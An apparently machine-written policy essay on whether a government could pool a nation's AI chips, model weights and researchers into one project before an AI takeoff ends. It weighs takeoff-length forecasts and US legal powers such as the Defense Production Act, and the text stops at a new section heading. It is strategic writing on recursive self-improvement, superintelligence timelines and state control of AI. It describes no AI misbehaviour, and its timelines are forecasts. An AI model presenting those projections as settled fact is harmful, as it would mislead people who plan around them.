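# Can governments pool national AI compute before a takeoff ends?

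## What would be pooled, and which two durations are compared

A country's capacity to build advanced AI depends mostly on specialized chips, the people who know how to use them, and the models those people have already trained. In the United States, these are spread across several competing companies, and nobody directs them as a whole. Consolidation, or pooling, would make them available to a single project. A government might want this once AI begins to improve itself quickly, either to stay ahead of a foreign rival or to better control what the AI systems are doing.

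Suppose officials learn that an AI system at a domestic company now does most of that company's research, including the research on its own successor. The company uses perhaps a tenth of the country's chips. The rest belong to cloud providers, who rent them out, and to rival AI companies, who want them for their own models. The officials decide that the company's project should use most of the country's chips. They now have to persuade their colleagues, find legal authority or strike a deal, switch machines over from other people's work, and get rival teams to cooperate. The AI keeps improving in the meantime, so if it is far beyond human ability within a year, they have less than a year to do all this.

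Parts of this case already exist. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work without people, but more than 90% of it was at least a collaboration between people and Claude.

### Chips, model weights and people

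AI compute is the stock of specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models, along with the power and networks the chips need. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *AI Chip Users* (2026), a data set from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures peak speed but leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal for running one job across different companies' fleets.

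Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute each lab was using at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents: about 1.74 million at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, 1 million at Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. The uncertainty is large (DeepMind's figure could be from 1 to 2.5 million), but by the medians OpenAI used only about 28% of the five labs' total. Concentration, the share of a country's AI compute that its largest project can use, must be lower still for the United States, because much American compute is outside these labs. The five together probably used less than half of the world's supply, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

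OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so a government that took over Anthropic would get its researchers, models and rental contracts, but Amazon, Google and others would still own the chips. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so negotiating with those five companies would cover most of it.

Many of those chips are also in use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its roughly one billion users. A government that wanted all of it for research would have to cut those users off.

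The second thing to pool is model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Because weights are files, a project can copy them without taking anything out of service, though protecting the copies from theft is a separate problem. The third thing to pool is researchers, who can resign.

Consolidation can happen to different degrees. Under *legal control*, a government has authority over the assets but leaves them working as before. Under *reallocation*, the chips stay where they are but are used for a single project. Under *relocation*, chips and people move. Private companies already practice reallocation. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. Epoch AI estimates the rent for Colossus 1 and part of a second site at up to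 $15 billion a year.

### Why pool chips instead of making more

Takeoff is the period from AI that can do most AI research work to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Forecasters disagree widely about how long takeoff would last. Whether a country can build more compute before takeoff ends also depends on what drives it.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates three feedback loops by their delays. AI can improve AI software, where the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model. AI can design better chips, but factories then need many months to adopt the design and produce the chips in quantity. AI with robots can build more chip factories, which takes years. The software loop would probably start first. Forethought puts the chance that this loop is strong enough on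 its own to keep progress accelerating at about 50%, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. If it is, much of the takeoff could run on chips that existed when it began. New factories would then come too late, and the quick way for a government to give one project many more chips would be to take them from other domestic users.

Progress that needs better chips or more factories would be less sudden. That would leave more time for pooling and make it less urgent, since new production could also enlarge a project.

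### The stages of consolidation

Consolidation time runs from the day a government first recognizes the need to the day the pooled resources do useful joint work. The table divides it into five stages. The months are invented round numbers, used only to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Stage | What ends it | Months, unprepared | Months, prepared |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Recognition | The government accepts that takeoff is under way | 2 | 1 |
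| Decision | Its leaders choose what to pool, and how deeply | 1 | 0.5 |
| Legal order or negotiation | The project has a right to the assets | 2 | 0.5 |
| Technical execution | Chips, weights and staff are ready for it | 3 | 2 |
| Joint work | The combined teams produce something useful | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | 5 |

Recognition can be difficult because even company insiders may not be sure what their AI is doing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from an outside evaluator with unusually deep access, but much of the non-public evidence was open to several readings, leaving both METR's researchers and Anthropic's own with significant uncertainty. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A government could demand to see the redacted parts, but it would face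 the same ambiguity.

Governments can shorten this stage by arranging early access to information from inside the labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. The company also presents its published figures as a way to give governments better visibility. An official who has followed such figures for a year will need less convincing than one who first hears of them in an emergency.

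For pooling to succeed, the five stages must together be shorter than what remains of the takeoff when the first one begins. Write *C* for the sum of the stages, *T* for the length of the takeoff and *s* for the time already gone when recognition begins. The condition is then

*C* < *T* − *s*,

where *s* is negative if the government starts before takeoff does.

Suppose a takeoff lasts 12 months and an unprepared government needs 10 months to pool national AI compute. If it starts three months before the takeoff begins, the pool is working by month 7, five months before the takeoff ends. If it starts at month 6, it finishes at month 16, four months too late. In a three-year takeoff, the same government could start halfway through, at month 18, and finish at month 28 with eight months left. A government that needs only 5 months, because it did much of the work beforehand, could start at month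 6 of the one-year takeoff and finish one month before the end.

Adding up the stages slightly overstates how long pooling takes, because some can overlap. Engineers can start preparing machines before the legal work is finished, in which case the longest chain of dependent steps determines the total time. But the condition is only a minimum, since a pool that starts work one day before superintelligence arrives would meet it without achieving anything.

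The effort can still be useful if the government misses the deadline for the full pool. Say the leading company uses 30% of the country's compute and a single cloud provider holds another 30%. The government that started at month 6 might spend two months on recognition, one on the decision and one on a contract that switches this provider's chips over, with no teams to merge. From month 10, the project would have twice as many chips for the last two months. Legal control alone, which arrives at month 11 on the table's figures for an unprepared government, adds no compute, but it could still let officials decide who gets a copy of the weights or order the company to stop.

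### What the speed of takeoff leaves time for

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the classic treatment of how takeoff speed limits what anyone can do in response. Bostrom measures takeoff from when a machine matches an ordinary human adult in general ability to when it reaches "strong superintelligence", which is vastly more intelligent than all of present humanity combined. Most forecasters use an earlier endpoint.

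A *slow* takeoff in this scheme lasts decades or centuries. It offers "excellent opportunities for human political processes to adapt and respond". States can try one approach after another, train experts, and negotiate treaties. A *fast* takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and "[n]obody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." Any human response would have to be very simple or planned in advance, like opening the briefcase that holds a president's nuclear codes. A *moderate* takeoff lasts months or years, which gives people some chance to act but little time to analyze the situation or solve hard coordination problems. They cannot build new political systems or security regimes, although "extant systems could be applied to the new challenge".

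Nearly all recent arguments about pooling concern moderate takeoffs, but "fast" and "slow" have different meanings in them than in Bostrom's work. From here on, a fast takeoff is one that lasts less than about a year, and a slow takeoff is one that lasts several years. Bostrom would call both moderate.

In that class Bostrom does leave room for governments. If intelligence agencies were already watching the most promising projects, the host state would have "the option of nationalizing or shutting down any project" that seemed to be taking off. Legal control fits this well, since an order under an existing law to a company the state already knows would use an extant system. Deeper pooling fits less well, because it needs a new organization to run rival companies' chips and staff under common security, which looks more like the sort of thing Bostrom thinks there would be no time to develop.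 So his argument supports shallow pooling in a takeoff of months, but its support for deeper pooling is doubtful.

Pooling compute in time also depends on governments noticing that a takeoff is approaching. Bostrom thinks they would probably nationalize a project they believed was close to takeoff, but he does not rule out a total intelligence failure, because breakthroughs are hard to forecast, bureaucracies can be rigid, and industry may lobby against alarming talk about a profitable business. Public attention to AI is much greater now than in 2014, which makes complete surprise less likely, but a late agreement is still quite possible.

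One of the book's worked examples shows why. Bostrom sets the rate of improvement equal to the design effort going into a system divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. Let outside effort be a constant *c*, and let recalcitrance fall in proportion as the system's intelligence *I* rises. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*,

and Bostrom sets the pace so that capability doubles every 18 months. At the "crossover" the system contributes as much design effort as everyone outside it, and the equation becomes

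d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*.

The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. The equation gives growth of a little under fourfold in the first year, so the remaining factor of about 260 comes in the last six months. Officials who wait for dramatic results would see a year of brisk but unremarkable growth and then have half a year left, which is less than the unprepared government in the table needs. This is only an illustration, and physical limits would eventually stop growth from following the curve. But in any accelerating takeoff, growth is concentrated toward the end to some degree, which favors governments that act on early signs.

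The slow pace of institutions makes the case for preparation even stronger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that technology can accelerate without human institutions speeding up too. It illustrates this by compressing a century of history into ten years, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Consolidation also consists mostly of steps that run on human schedules, such as meetings, court hearings and contracts. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers might help significantly, but they expect the speed of human brains and the calendars of institutions to remain a bottleneck.

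But a government can do much of the work before any takeoff. It can draft its orders, sign standby contracts with chip owners, clear researchers for secret work and rehearse switching a data center from one user to another. If a takeoff lasts months, these preparations may determine whether the government can pool compute in time. Bostrom notes that in a takeoff lasting decades, better solutions would make most early preparations obsolete.

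MacAskill and Moorhouse might not welcome this use of their argument. They fear a concentration of power that nobody could later undo, so their list of preparations includes keeping access to frontier AI open to many parties. A bad government could also use a plan that lets a state pool everything in five months.

A slow takeoff might also give a lagging country, one with less total AI compute, time to put nearly all its compute into one project while the leading country's compute stays divided among companies. The lagging country's project might then match or outgrow any single project in the leading country, unless the leading country used the extra time to pool its compute too.

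## Forecasting models of how long takeoff lasts

Nobody has seen a takeoff, so every figure for its length comes from a simulation, a survey or somebody's judgment. The most detailed simulation comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which takeoff lasts about nine months. *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains how the simulation works. The group revised the model in August 2026, and in November it published much more urgent forecasts after METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled.

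### From an automated coder to superintelligence

The simulation follows one leading AI project and estimates how much the project's own AI speeds up its software research. It measures progress in *effective compute*, the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so an algorithm that doubles efficiency counts the same as doubling the computation.

The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace the project's whole coding staff. To estimate when that will happen, the December 2025 version extrapolated the trend in METR's data on the longest coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It slowed the trend to account for expected limits on chips, investment and hiring, and sped it up to account for the help AI gives its own developers. This stage mostly determines when takeoff begins, while the next two determine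 how long it lasts.

In the second stage, AI acquires what the group calls research taste, the judgment to choose a direction, pick experiments worth running and learn from the results. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human's taste and makes human researchers obsolete. The stage is short if AI already has good taste when coding becomes automated, and if taste improves fast as effective compute grows.

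The project's chips limit both stages. An automated coder might prepare a thousand experiments overnight, but the project can run only as many as its chips allow, so further improvements in coding add less and less. Better taste partly gets around this limit because a researcher who picks better experiments learns more from the same chips, which is why the fastest takeoffs in the simulation come from taste.

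In the third stage, AI improves AI without people. This stage ends at superintelligence, which the group defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The length of this stage depends heavily on whether each doubling takes less time than the one before. The doublings here are of the factor by which AI speeds up software research. Let *b* be the length of one doubling divided by the length of the previous one. If the first takes *d* months, then *n* doublings take

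*d*(1 − *bⁿ*) / (1 − *b*)

months (or simply *dn* when *b* is 1). Suppose the first doubling takes four months and superintelligence is ten doublings away, both invented numbers. With *b* at 0.7, the ten doublings take 13 months. With *b* at 1 they take 40 months, and with *b* at 1.2 nearly nine years. A modest disagreement about *b* therefore separates a takeoff that would outrun most governments from one that would outlast several of them.

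The group uses the term "taste-only singularity" for the case where better taste alone, with no new chips and no better coding, brings *b* below 1. Whether this happens depends on estimates of how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than median ones do, how fast AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how fast new ideas become harder to find. The first two lower *b*, and the third raises it.

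The median estimates of Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, give a *b* of about 1.2, so taste alone does not produce a runaway. But *b* is below 1 in 38% of the simulations and below 0.7, roughly the value in the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, in 17%. Real takeoffs would also go faster than *b* implies, since the project keeps adding chips and coding automation still helps somewhat. Superintelligence follows the superhuman AI researcher within months in some simulations, while in others progress stalls until the project has more compute.

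### What the forecasters concluded in December 2025

With Lifland's estimates, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would come less than a year after an automated coder, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%.

Lifland adjusted the second figure much more because the model omits AI that designs chips, runs factories and automates the wider economy. These have longer lead times than software, but a year might be enough for them to matter, and they could keep a takeoff going that would otherwise stall. Lifland also expected projects with vast amounts of AI labor to shift to research that needs fewer experiments. Lifland thought that unknown errors in the model pointed toward a slower takeoff, but that these considerations outweighed them.

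The adjustment raises the chance of a takeoff lasting between one and three years from 17% to 30%. Preparation matters most for pooling in this range, because a government that needs ten months to pool compute could succeed or fail depending on when it starts. Lifland assigns the remaining 40% to takeoffs longer than three years or to no takeoff.

Small differences in judgment change these results a good deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, used the same model as his colleague Lifland but expected AI's taste to improve faster, setting that parameter to 3.0 rather than Lifland's 2.1. An AI Futures Project comparison found that switching only this number to Lifland's value lengthened Kokotajlo's takeoff from 1 year to 1.75 years. The nine-month difference is almost as long as the unprepared government in the earlier table takes to consolidate its compute.

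### The August update

The December version was biased toward very fast takeoffs because software improvements took effect in it as soon as they were discovered. In practice, a project usually has to train a model with an improvement before benefiting from it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added this delay in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by explicitly simulating the leading model's training run. The change made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

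In the invented example above, where the first doubling takes four months and *b* is 0.7, the fifth takes just under one month. Training a new leading model takes about three months by Forethought's estimate, so doublings could keep getting shorter only if the project found quicker ways to use its discoveries, such as updating an existing model.

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, also adjusted the results by hand for things the model omits. The endpoint was *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. To allow for AI that speeds up chip production, Halstead gave each simulation a maximum takeoff length of two years, five years, ten years or no maximum, with equal probability. Halstead also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months, to allow for unknown steps that must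 happen one after another. The AI Futures Project published the resulting distribution as a chart, but the maximums alone imply at least a 25% chance of a takeoff within two years, 50% within five and 75% within ten.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both predicted a faster takeoff than the model did. All three therefore adjusted the simulation's results toward a faster takeoff in at least some respect, even after a change had slowed the simulation down.

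### Davidson and Houlden's model

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden model what happens once AI can fully automate AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. Their key parameter, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

If *r* is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as much AI research labor. The extra labor more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.5, the extra labor is not enough to make up for that difficulty, and progress slows down. The dividing line is an *r* of 1. In the simplest version, where research labor grows in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.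 An *r* of 2 gives a ratio of about 0.7, and an *r* of 0.8 gives about 1.2. The AI Futures Project's *b* measures doublings of a different quantity, so the match is loose, but its old and new central estimates are on opposite sides of Davidson and Houlden's dividing line.

Their full model also includes the initial speed-up from automating research and how far software efficiency is from its limits. They estimate a roughly 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, with growth in both chips and software.

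These figures estimate how much progress occurs within a year, whereas Lifland's estimate the time until superintelligence. A government needs to know how much time it has, and three years of progress might not be enough to reach superintelligence. The AI Futures Project also objects to the method. Davidson and Houlden infer *r* mainly from how little compute AI needs to match an earlier level of performance, and they convert better AI into a larger number of parallel workers. The AI Futures Project considers research taste a more natural measure because it expects better choices of experiments to drive most of an explosion.

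### Why takeoff might be slow

The strongest argument for a slow takeoff is that AI research needs chips as well as thinking, and more thinking cannot fully replace chips. How much it can replace them is uncertain, and this greatly affects how long a takeoff would last.

The speedup from extra research labor depends on how labor combines with experiment compute. With labor *L* and compute *K* both starting at 1, a hundredfold increase in labor makes research ten times as fast if the pace of software progress is √(*LK*), but only 1.98 times as fast if it is 2/(1/*L* + 1/*K*). Under the second formula, extra labor alone can never more than double the pace. Researchers would soon be waiting for their experiments to finish, and superintelligence would not arrive until more chips were available.

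Other delays could add to this one. Lifland lists shortages of training data as one, which the AI Futures Model does not treat separately. Some experiments have to run one after another, however many AI researchers are available. Even after AI research is automated, fields such as biology and engineering might still need slow tests in the physical world.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* puts much more weight on a slow takeoff. Its clock starts when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and stops when AI clearly surpasses even the most brilliant people in nine fields out of ten. It gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, close to Lifland's figure for a different span, but the median is four years and there is a 25% chance of more than ten. On this forecast, a country that needed two years to pool its compute would still have a good chance of finishing in time.

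### How far AI has already automated AI research

These arguments were mostly theoretical until 2026, when companies and outside evaluators began to measure the effect of AI on AI research. The best-known figure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August. That estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it doesn't show whether Claude made progress faster.

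Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's attempt to measure the pace of Anthropic's progress. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment was that the pace had doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

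Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why doubling the pace of progress would require a much larger increase in research labor. Suppose chips and software normally contribute equally to progress. If chips keep improving at the old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, as in the square-root formula above, tripling the pace of software takes nine times the labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra estimates a labor speed-up of about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic staff reported informally. If the feedback compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

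The calculation also bears on the case for a slow takeoff. Even if AI has sped up overall progress by only 1.7 times, software must be improving somewhat more than twice as fast as before. That already exceeds the ceiling in the second formula, so chips probably do not limit research that tightly. They could still impose a higher ceiling, such as five times the old pace, which METR's data could not yet show.

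The measurement is open to doubt. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of 1.4 times. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. With 1.4 in place of 2, Cotra's first two steps would give a labor speed-up of about threefold. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to resolve this doubt.

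Research taste has the most influence on the AI Futures Model's results. According to the AI Futures Project, preliminary results from P-Zero Research show Claude Opus 5 matching expert humans in research taste on a set of verifiable tasks. This work led Lifland to raise the estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, which favors a faster takeoff. Kokotajlo's estimate was already 3.0 and did not change.

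However, verifiable tasks may not capture everything good researchers do. An AI could be very good at learning from a limited number of experiments and still be poor at finding ideas that change what is worth testing. If a takeoff needs many such ideas, people may remain a bottleneck for longer than P-Zero's results suggest. But takeoff could begin before AI can invent methods as well as the best researchers if steady tuning and well-chosen experiments are enough.

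### The November forecasts

METR's finding led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

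These dates limit the time available to a government that started work on the day of the forecast, but they do not directly give the length of a takeoff. On 10 November 2026, less than 14 months remained until 2028, and these estimates gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at nearly everything by then.

The group based its forecast on several simple extrapolations as well as its model. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives a date of July or September 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, and extending self-reported labor speed-ups gives mid-2028. A simple model by Davidson gives superintelligence in about a year if software alone can sustain the explosion. In the simulations that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, but it was later when the group also required a smaller speed-up in May.

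That last method is somewhat suspect because the matching simulations come from the extreme end of the old forecast. In August, even the most aggressive of the group's model-based distributions gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November. If the model's structure caused the failure, selecting the runs that happened to match does not fix it. The group explored several explanations for the failure and reached no strong conclusion.

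A pilot survey in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) also underestimated the pace. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. A doubling at one company in 2026 does not meet the survey's condition, but it makes 8% look low.

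Others doubt that the acceleration will continue at this rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and warns against plans that work only if everything happens that year. This is good advice for pooling, because a government should have a useful step it can take in six months but should not give up on deeper pooling over one forecast that leaves no time for it.

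The November evidence also shows that observers may disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company said it might imminently meet the threshold, while Cotra read METR's findings as showing that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold at the time. A government that waits for everyone to agree that a threshold has been crossed could lose several months.

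### What the models cannot show

A forecast of takeoff length can look more scientific than it is. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its model's parameters, that the rest are intuitive guesses, and that its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough. Kokotajlo called the model the best available for an intelligence explosion, but he trusted its forecast of takeoff speed less than its forecast of when takeoff would start. He also thought that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than the following year's new data would.

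Better data may also become harder to get, leaving officials with the least reliable measurements when they most need to know how much time remains. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that by 2027 METR would give up measuring the length of tasks AI can do, because longer tests cost more to build and to try on people. It would then be hard to tell steady exponential growth from the start of an explosion. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

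The AI Futures Model takes the leading project's compute as an input but does not account for a government suddenly multiplying it, which makes its forecasts less useful for planning consolidation. If chips limit research, pooling them would shorten the takeoff. OpenAI used about 28% of the compute of the five large American labs at the end of 2025. A project with all of it would have about 3.6 times as much, which by the square-root formula would make software research 1.9 times as fast, not counting any additional AI researchers run on the extra chips. A takeoff with a year left might then end in about six months. A government that pools compute to gain more control would have to keep some of the chips out of this research, or use them to study and test the AI.

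### Slowing takeoff on purpose

The forecasts also leave out what governments might do to slow AI down. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. They therefore estimate roughly the shortest time a government should expect to have, which it could extend by intervening.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that legislation require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

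If a takeoff passed through four such models, the waits would add 8 to 12 months. In the earlier example, a government that needed 10 months and started at month 6 of a one-year takeoff finished four months too late. With the waits, the takeoff would last 20 to 24 months, and the same government would finish with at least four months left. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a company could continue research with its older model during each wait. Courts and legislators would also have to put the rule in place before takeoff, or they would use up some of the time it was meant to add. The rule would not bind companies in other countries, so a government that feared a foreign rival would be under pressure to waive it.

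A much longer delay would need an international agreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes one in which the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a scenario the group recommends but does not predict. Ten extra years would give a government ample time to pool compute, though it might then have less reason to do so.

The estimates in the table use different starting and finishing points, so their durations are not directly comparable. Lifland's 30% probability of a takeoff of under a year predates METR's report, which led the whole group to expect faster progress.

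| Forecast | From | To | Length and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, December 2025, model with Lifland's estimates | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Under 1 year: 26%; under 3 years: 43% |
| Lifland's own view, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Under 1 year: 30%; under 3 years: 60% |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 1 year; 1.75 years with Lifland's value for improvement in taste |
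| Halstead's caps, August 2026 | Automated coder | Top-expert-dominating AI | Within 2 years: at least 25%; 5 years: at least 50%; 10 years: at least 75% |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Full automation of AI research | No fixed endpoint | Over 3 years of progress in under 1 year: about 60%; over 10 years of progress: about 20% |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year: 25%; under 4 years: 50%; under 10 years: 75% |
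| Cotra, naive extrapolation | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Under 1 year; no probability given |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 10 November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Under 14 months: 35% to 65% |

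## How quickly US law lets a government take control

A president who took the November forecasts seriously would want legal powers that work within weeks. In the earlier illustration, an unprepared government needed two months to get a right to the assets, and a prepared one needed half a month. US law offers several such powers, and a president can invoke most of them with a signature. It is harder to determine whether each power covers chips, model weights or people, and whether courts would uphold its use.

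The times in this table are rough judgments of how soon each route could take effect if nobody sued.

| Route | Time to take effect | Chips | Model weights | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order under the Defense Production Act | Hours to three weeks | Yes, by buying computing time | Doubtful | No |
| Allocation under the same Act | Weeks | Probably | Doubtful | No |
| Emergency economic powers | A day | Only where foreigners have an interest | Only where foreigners have an interest | No |
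| Contract | Days to months | If the owner agrees | If the company agrees | If they agree |
| New act of Congress | Days to over a year | Yes | Yes | Only through something like a draft |
| Seizure on the president's own authority | A day | Until a court stops it | Until a court stops it | No |

### Priority orders and allocations

A president would probably try the Defense Production Act first. As the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains, Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and fill them before other work, when this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government could not get enough of it without badly disrupting the civilian market. Both findings would be easy to defend for AI chips during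 a takeoff.

A priority order could pool chips without anyone moving or seizing them. The government would sign a priority-rated contract with the leading AI company. Commerce Department rules require the holder of a rated contract to pass the rating on to its suppliers, so the AI company would place rated orders for computing time with Amazon, Google and other large owners of chips. Those owners would have to fill the rated orders before unrated ones. The rules normally give a supplier 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject a rated order, and much less in some emergencies. Cloud providers already sell computing time to almost anyone, so this would be a fairly ordinary use of the Defense Production Act.

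Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. An allocation order could reserve half of every large data center for the project, including chips that the owners do not rent out. But agencies have much less practice with allocation than with priority orders. They would need longer to write the order, and the owners would have more reason to sue.

It is doubtful whether the Act covers model weights. The rules let a supplier turn down an order for something it does not supply, and AI companies sell access to their best models, not copies of the weights. The government could reply that the weights already exist and cost almost nothing to copy. A February 2026 article in Lawfare, a website on national security law, argued that what the Act can do to an AI company depends entirely on what the government demands. An order to hand the weights to a competitor would be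 extreme compared with a modest demand for ordinary access to a model.

Nothing in the Act plainly compels researchers to work. A rated contract binds the company, but its employees can resign, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labor except as punishment for a crime. The Act is more useful when people are willing to help. It allows for a pool of industry executives who volunteer for government service. It also allows for voluntary agreements, which give rival companies a defense against antitrust suits when they work together. Companies that merged their research teams would want that protection from the first day, but the Attorney General has to approve the agreement first.

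### An act that keeps expiring

Most of the Act is temporary. In December 2025, Congress extended it only until September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding law, moves the expiration date to December 11, 2026. As of December 5, 2026, Title I was therefore due to expire in six days unless Congress renewed it again.

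The Defense Production Act could lapse again. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses in the last 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. They can arguably still place rated orders under umbrella contracts that already had a rating. If a government had signed such contracts with the big cloud providers before a lapse, it could therefore keep some of its power to pool chips if a takeoff began during the lapse. The Act's sections on voluntary agreements do not expire.

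A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the expiring powers to 2031 but restrict the president's use of Title I to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. This would barely slow a president down, because presidents can declare national emergencies on their own. More importantly, the bill would limit the president's control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year, plus a single extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

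This limit would hardly matter in a fast takeoff. In a three-year takeoff, if courts treated AI chips or computing time as a material, an allocation that began in month 10 would have to end by about month 28, eight months before superintelligence. The government would need a more lasting arrangement by then, such as a contract or a new law, and 18 months should be enough time to get one.

### Emergency economic powers

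The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is faster but narrower. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can block transactions in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The order can take effect the day it is signed. A president could use the act to cut off some foreign customers of American data centers, which would free chips for American users, or to freeze a foreign investor's stake in an AI company. But the act does not authorize the president to take Amazon's chips and give them to Anthropic. For pooling, it would mostly help keep assets from leaving the country.

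An older law, Section 706 of the Communications Act, comes closer to allowing a takeover. It lets a president who proclaims a state or threat of war take control of wire communication facilities, and it requires the government to compensate the owners. Congress had telephone and telegraph companies in mind. A government lawyer might argue that a data center is such a facility because customers reach it over a network, but a court could easily reject this, since a data center mainly computes.

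### Contracts and the money to pay for them

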